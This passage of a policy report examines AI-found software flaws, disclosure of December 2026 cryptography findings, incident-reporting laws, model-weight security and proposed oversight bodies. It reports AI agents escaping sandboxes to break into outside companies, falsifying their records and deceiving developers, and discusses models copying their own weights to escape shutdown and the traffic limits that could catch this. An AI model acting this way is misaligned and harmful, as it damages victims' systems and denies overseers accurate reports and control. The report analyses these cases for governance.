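The process is also small. The intelligence director's office reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through it in the 2023 fiscal year, but did not say how many the government kept secret. In 2026, Anthropic was reporting several hundred flaws a month to open-source maintainers. The board normally meets monthly, so it can't debate each of those.

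People who defend keeping some flaws secret argue that using them to spy on hostile states and terrorists also prevents harm, and that if the United States disclosed every flaw it found, it would give up a tool its rivals would keep. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and Western researchers believe its intelligence service gets the information.

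The usual counterexample is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the exploit, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The thieves published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts. The hospitals should have installed the patch in the two months before the attack, but they would have had years to do so if the NSA had warned Microsoft earlier.

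Much of the disagreement over whether to keep or disclose a flaw depends on how often outsiders find the same one. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-days for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and estimated that others discover about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public bug records to put the rate at 15 to 20%. If, as an invented example, a rival's discovery would do ten times as much harm as a year of exclusive use is worth, keeping the flaw is worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery is below 10%. In that case, the RAND estimate favours keeping the flaw, while the estimate in *Taking Stock* favours disclosing it.

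This is a simplification, because some people who rediscover a flaw report it. But both figures describe human searchers. If an open-weight model can find a flaw that an American model found seven months earlier, the chance of rediscovery within a year could be well over half for that kind of flaw. On the same ratio, keeping such a flaw secret would not be worth the risk. The NSA could test this by running the newest open-weight models on software that contains flaws it has kept, and disclosing any the models find.

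If an AI company reports a flaw it discovers to the software's maker and the government at the same time, no agency can keep the flaw secret from the maker. Anthropic already reports flaws directly to open-source maintainers. The method doesn't work for flaws where there is no single maker to tell, and two companies announced flaws of this kind in December 2026.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

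Public-key cryptography lets computers that share no secret agree on an encryption key and check each other's digital signatures. Browsers, banks and software updates depend on it. Most of it still uses RSA or elliptic-curve algorithms. A large enough quantum computer could break these, so governments were already replacing them with "post-quantum" standards.

On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards, that unreleased models had found. Anthropic said the method was no practical threat but that the company was "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

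On Wednesday the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which includes those same two standards. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the problem was. The price of Bitcoin fell sharply, and cybersecurity shares rose sharply.

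On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and had nothing to do with Monday's papers. Both companies will move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that encryption was not about to collapse.

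The hurry makes sense even without an immediate threat, because adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule for this. Data is at risk if

years the data must stay secret + years the switch takes > years until an attacker can break the encryption.

If a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years and it needs three years to switch encryption, the records are safe only if attackers can't break its current encryption for 23 years. Switching doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied, so finishing in six months instead would give an eavesdropper two and a half fewer years to collect traffic. An earlier order moved US federal agencies' deadline to finish switching from 2035 to 2030, but they could still be exposed for several years longer than the two AI companies.

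### Where disclosure practice falls short

Reporting a mathematical weakness in an algorithm to one maintainer isn't enough, because the makers of all the affected products have to replace the algorithm. They won't do that without a public warning, but attackers will also learn from the warning that there is a weakness to find.

Telling the government first was defensible here. The NSA employs expert cryptographers who can judge the findings, and it can warn other agencies and allies. British officials soon confirmed that the discovery was real. But the NSA also breaks codes, and it could read more messages the longer others keep using a weak algorithm. Its record is mixed. In the 1970s it helped strengthen the US Data Encryption Standard against a method of attack that IBM's designers agreed to keep secret and that academics did not publish until 1990. But it also pressed for a shorter key,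 which made the standard easier to break by brute force.

Such a secret is unlikely to last 16 years now, since two companies separately found the December weaknesses while testing their models in recent months. The companies pointed out that American labs aren't the only ones doing research. Their case for withholding the methods is good for about a year, while the people with the most sensitive data switch, and weakens after that.

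Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to defend, because outsiders began guessing at once. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of the guesses. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's advice that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed, while RSA and a larger curve might do as a stopgap. An engineer whose equipment can't yet run the new standards needs to know which of them is right, while a capable attacker can read the same clues and has more time to test them.

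Security researchers have tried partial secrecy before. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into network addresses. He worked quietly with the main software makers, who released patches together on 8 July. He also asked everyone not to speculate about the details for a month, but another researcher publicly guessed them within two weeks. Kaminsky at least had a patch ready on the first day, whereas in December 2026 the replacement standards existed but most of the work of installing them remained.

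Anthropic and OpenAI followed the spirit of coordinated disclosure by warning defenders before publishing an attack. The 90-day custom also keeps everybody honest by setting a date, so a software maker knows when the details will come out and the public eventually learns whether the finder was right. The December statement gives no date for naming the algorithms or for letting independent cryptographers check the work, and the government has a say in both.

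NIST could coordinate cases like this, since it publishes the standards and doesn't collect intelligence. It could show the findings to a few outside cryptographers under a nondisclosure agreement, name the affected algorithms as soon as the cryptographers confirm the findings, and set a date for publishing the methods. Naming an algorithm early would help some attackers choose where to look, but those attackers could already guess. The people running hospitals and water systems would know what to replace first.

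## Reporting incidents, duties on developers and who is in charge

Coordinated disclosure covers how to handle a discovered software flaw, but not what a developer must do when its own model has used one to break into another company. AI safety and cybersecurity laws now apply to parts of that problem, but none covers all of it.

### One break-in under today's rules

Suppose a Californian AI company is testing an unreleased model on its own computers. An agent gets onto the internet, exploits an unknown flaw in a commercial database program, and breaks into a medium-sized cloud hosting company in Belgium that also has British customers. It copies login details and some customers' names and addresses. The hosting company spends $2 million on repairs, and nobody is hurt.

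This example is invented, but it resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has also reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments.

| Rule and status | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Who would report this break-in |
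|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | Probably nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably nobody |
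| EU AI Act and its code of practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market, to the EU's AI Office | Under the code, 5 days for a serious cyber breach and 2 for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably nobody, because the model is unreleased |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties in force since 11 September 2026 | Makers of software and connected devices, to a national response team and ENISA | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, then a final report | Perhaps the database's maker |
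| EU NIS2 directive, applied through national laws | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, to a national response team or regulator | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within a further month | The hosting company |
| EU and UK data protection law | Organisations responsible for personal data, to the data protection regulator | 72 hours | The hosting company |
| UK NIS Regulations 2018 | Essential services and larger digital services, to their regulator | 72 hours | The hosting company, if the effect on its British service is substantial |
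| US CIRCIA rule, not yet in force | Critical infrastructure operators, to CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | Nobody yet |

A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule also requires publicly traded American companies to tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. A $2 million loss might be material to a small company but would hardly matter to a developer worth hundreds of billions.

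### Why the developer might owe no report

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with heavier duties for those with revenue above $500 million. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, theft of model weights and loss of control of a model, count only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Five hundred break-ins like the Belgian one would together do that much damage, but the law counts each one separately.

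The fourth kind is the most likely to apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception has to happen outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent that escapes its sandbox through a flaw may not have deceived anyone. But OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records in July, so a lawyer could argue either that the incident qualifies or that it doesn't.

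New York's final version of the RAISE Act closely follows California's definitions but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline applies only to incidents that the law defines as reportable.

Under the EU's code of practice, a developer must report serious breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days of learning that its model was involved. But the AI Act's duties depend on the developer putting the model on the European market. The European Commission's guidelines also count internal use as putting a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for outsiders or affects people's rights in the EU. The copied customer data might bring our unreleased model under that rule, but this would have to be argued. In July, about 5% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that customers could use, so OpenAI's duty to report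 in the EU may have depended on those agents.

A developer can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign the code, so the code's five-day deadline doesn't apply to Meta, but the Act still requires the company to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

### Why the victim might owe five

Although the hosting company knows the least about what happened, it could have to file five reports within three days, two under NIS2, two under European and British data protection law, and one under Britain's 2018 regulations. The developer has the agent's reasoning, commands and training records, but may not have to report the incident to any regulator.

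Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the maker of the database program must report a flaw once there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited it. An AI agent may not count as a malicious actor if no criminal is behind it. The danger to the program's other users is the same whatever the intruder's motives, so the Commission should make clear that the term covers agents.

American victims also face overlapping rules. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out that a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reported that forthcoming rules would give government contractors 72 hours to report a breach.

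Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 to bring order to incident reporting, but the duty to report begins only once CISA's final rule takes effect. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) described a missed legal deadline and further delays. CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October with its scope still unsettled, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). The rule was still awaiting review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

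Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said a lot of attention had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule into existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for several kinds of incident report. A British bill would speed up reporting by requiring a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, both sent to the NCSC as well as the regulator.

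A single form would save the Belgian company time, but the developer's report would still be missing. In July, OpenAI didn't connect its own models to the intrusion until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out, so Hugging Face could not have named the source in a report filed within 72 hours.

Legislators could close much of this gap by requiring a developer to report whenever one of its agents gains unauthorised access to an outside system, whether or not the model is on sale and however small the damage. The developer would also have to tell the victim at once. The rule would need to set a minimum standard for monitoring agents, because the deadline would start when the developer learns of the break-in, and a company that monitors its agents badly may never learn of it.

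### Models used only inside a company

SB 53 does cover internal models in another way. Large developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. An official who read a good summary might have asked OpenAI about its agents' message board before July. But a summary covers only what the developer has noticed and thinks could become catastrophic, and in May and June OpenAI's staff didn't understand what they were seeing.

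Employees may notice dangers that their company does not report. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The law mainly protects staff who work on critical safety risks, so a network engineer who finds something odd may have less protection.

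Airlines learn a great deal from near misses. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report them confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate aviation. AI companies have few similar schemes. An assessment of 24 countries led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*) found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used public information up to August, so it could have missed confidential schemes between companies and governments.

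### Keeping model weights from thieves

Both fields agree that developers should protect model weights. Cybersecurity specialists see the weights as an expensive trade secret that a foreign intelligence service would like to steal. AI safety researchers find a stolen model as worrying as an open-weight one, because the thief can strip out its safeguards. They also worry that a model might copy its own weights to an outside computer, where its developer couldn't switch it off.

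Some defences, such as limiting outgoing traffic, work against both a thief and an escaping model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. The British Library's attackers copied hundreds of gigabytes, so thieves can move data on roughly that scale if nobody limits the traffic. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 gigabytes a day, copying the weights takes about 100 days, or 50 if the copier compresses them by half. A security team has a fair chance of noticing in that time. The limit does not stop an employee from walking out with the weights on a disk, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, lists 38 ways to attack weights.

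SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their own practices for securing unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection. The EU AI Act is stricter and requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models and the buildings and machines that house them. Under the EU's code of practice, developers must also plan for outside criminals, insiders and any other attackers they expect, so each company decides whether to prepare for a foreign intelligence service. The European duty may not apply to a model used only inside the company. Ordinary cyber law protects the weights only indirectly, for example when a developer also runs a cloud service that NIS2 covers.

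Under the European code, a developer has five days to report the theft of a model's weights. In California, it has to report the theft only if somebody dies or is injured as a result, which might happen months later or never come to light. Officials need to hear about the theft while there is still time to warn people who might be attacked with the stolen model. A state or federal law should require developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights within a day or two, even if nobody has been hurt.

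### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

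1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and makes sure that problems get fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same things.
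4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The promise about unintended hacking is unusual because it covers break-ins by a misaligned model even when no criminal customer is involved. It also applies during training, so it includes the internal models that the EU AI Act may miss. None of the four layers specifically addresses the theft of model weights.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for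 the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor has examined any models.

The accord has no legal force, though its text leaves open the possibility of turning the promises into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks took it as evidence that the companies were accepting responsibility. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that several of the practices were already in place, but that OpenAI's failed in July.

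If our Californian developer had signed the accord, it would have broken its promise. The auditor and the board committee would hear about the break-in, but the accord wouldn't require anyone to tell the government or the Belgian company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, so it might bring a case against a signatory that misrepresented its controls. That would be an untested use of the FTC's powers, and the case would come long after the damage.

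Publishing the auditors' main findings would make the accord much more useful, because customers and insurers could see which company had fixed its sandboxes. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected in August to "secret, voluntary rules" when the White House withheld its framework for testing models, Fortune (2026) reported. The accord is better in that its text is public, but outsiders would still learn little about whether companies comply if only the board read the audit.

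### What companies and researchers want instead

More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, signed an open letter on 27 August (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Hugging Face also signed it. In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories ask every organisation to work on its defences as urgently as it would respond to an incident. They ask governments to fund help for hospitals, water utilities and local councils, and to speed up trusted access to capable models. They want AI companies to provide funding and make sure people can trace agents to whoever runs them.

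Tracing would have helped in July, when Hugging Face could see an intruder but couldn't tell whose it was. The rest of the letter is mostly sensible advice to defenders. The letter sets no deadlines or funding amounts, and it doesn't propose requiring developers to report break-ins by their own models. Many signatories sell security products and would gain customers if everyone followed the advice. A week later OpenAI promised $1 billion in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which includes subsidised access to its own cyber models, plus training and technical support. That could help a water company with no security staff a lot, though it may also leave the company dependent on OpenAI when the subsidy ends.

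OpenAI went further in October with *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls on governments to require developers, services that host models, companies that build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. It cites OpenAI's own incident at Hugging Face as a reason for stronger standards. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national rules, including clear ones on reporting incidents, and argued that developers should slow down if they can't otherwise meet safety standards.

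These proposals would bind OpenAI, which counts in their favour. But the company also stands to benefit from their details, because one federal framework would cost it less than a different law in every state, and large companies can meet paperwork requirements more easily than smaller rivals. Spreading duties over four groups is partly fair, since the Belgian company should secure its own servers. But only the developer could have kept the agent in its sandbox, and regulators shouldn't let the developer blame the victim for having a flaw.

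Qiao and colleagues sensibly propose assigning responsibility according to how much each organisation actually controls the model and its permissions, what it knows, and how well it can respond. They want countries to coordinate incident reports and responses, so that one platform's experience can protect others. For severe and irreversible dangers, developers would set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to roll back or shut down a system. The report came out of a programme of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, and its contributors include people from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei as well as European and international organisations. Some of the companies that would have to follow such rules thus helped with the report, much as OpenAI wrote its own blueprint. The harder problem is trust, because a company may not want a rival government to read about a serious flaw it has reported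 in its model.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reviewed OpenAI's earlier blueprint from June. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says terms such as "severe risk" and "critical safety incident" lack clear definitions, and compares them with CIRCIA, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed. The institute also notes that the blueprint would require CAISI to test models before release, but CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests ran late. An understaffed CAISI would then do little more than delay releases. Fifteen-day deadlines for companies to report incidents would likewise achieve little if nobody in government has time to read the reports.

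### A cyber agency or an AI institute

On the first day of the Belgian break-in, the hosting company needs help getting the intruder out, other users of the database program need a warning, and somebody has to make the developer stop its agents. CISA and Britain's NCSC are best placed to help the company and warn the other users, because they run emergency operations, know the operators of critical services, and already share warnings with foreign counterparts. If CIRCIA comes into force, CISA will also receive most of the relevant American reports.

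The drawback of putting a cyber agency in charge is that it may consider a case closed once the intruder is out and the flaw is patched. It has little reason to ask whether training rewarded the agent for breaking in, or whether the same model will later cheat elsewhere, such as in a hospital's billing system. If a model deceives its developer without touching anyone else's computer, that may not count as a cyber incident. A chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm, or giving dangerous help with a biological virus, does not count as one. An agency that measures its success by the intrusions it stops is likely to give these cases the lowest priority.

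An AI institute would be better at investigating the model. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. CAISI already coordinates early access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Its staff could compare the Belgian case with earlier tests of the same model, and look at biological risks and misalignment as well as hacking.

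But testing centres don't usually respond to emergencies around the clock, and they depend on developers for access. A company may share less with testers if the same office can punish it. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. Congress would have to give CAISI more staff, legal access to records and some independence before it could lead.

### An intelligence-led task force

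For now, the White House has put its security officials in charge. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is one of its vice chairs. The force adopted a charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Counted from the force's announcement, that deadline falls around the start of February 2027.

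The best argument for this arrangement is that intelligence officials can see things nobody else can, such as a foreign service preparing to steal a model's weights. They also have the president's attention. The task force got dates from six powerful companies about two months after the accord, while CISA's reporting rule has taken more than four years. With the FTC involved, the task force could in principle deal with consumer harm as well as spying.

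Its leaders might still put secrecy and competition with China first. An intelligence service would sometimes prefer to keep a flaw secret or use a capable model, and it isn't used to explaining its decisions to a foreign hosting company. Problems without an obvious foreign adversary, such as deceptive models, biased decisions or children's safety, could get little attention. This is a risk more than an observed failure, since the accord explicitly mentions alignment. The task force could help settle the question by specifying in its February report who must investigate a model that has misbehaved without harming national security.

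### A joint body with clear jobs

A joint body could combine the skills and give companies one place to report. Its usual weakness is that each agency waits for another to act, and the victim doesn't know whom to call. It could also add another form to the five the Belgian company already has to file.

A 2016 US presidential directive avoids this problem by dividing the response to a major cyber incident between agencies by task. The FBI pursues the attacker, the agency that is now CISA helps the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. Adding a fourth task, investigating the model, and assigning it to CAISI would fill the gap without creating another large institution.

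In the Belgian case, the developer would file one report within a day, and CISA would pass the technical details to its Belgian counterpart. CISA would lead until the intruder was out and other users were safe. CAISI would then lead, with a legal right to the agent's records and the power to ask that the model not be used until CAISI had answers. An incident with no intrusion, such as a model deceiving its testers, would go to CAISI from the start. Someone would need to settle disputes, for instance if an intelligence agency wanted to keep using the same model during the investigation. The safest choice for that role would be a senior official who answers to Congress and doesn't run any of the agencies.

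Britain could do much the same more cheaply, because the NCSC and the AI Security Institute already work together on tests. It would still need to require developers to tell them when something goes wrong. The institute's remit excludes bias and freedom of speech, so another regulator would have to handle those cases.

The agencies could compare these arrangements cheaply by running a joint exercise before choosing one. They could rehearse the Belgian break-in under each arrangement and measure how many hours pass before the developer stops its agents, the victim learns whose they were, and other users of the database program get a warning. They should also rehearse a case in which a model deceives its developer but breaks into nothing, to see whether anyone on a security-led team takes responsibility for it.
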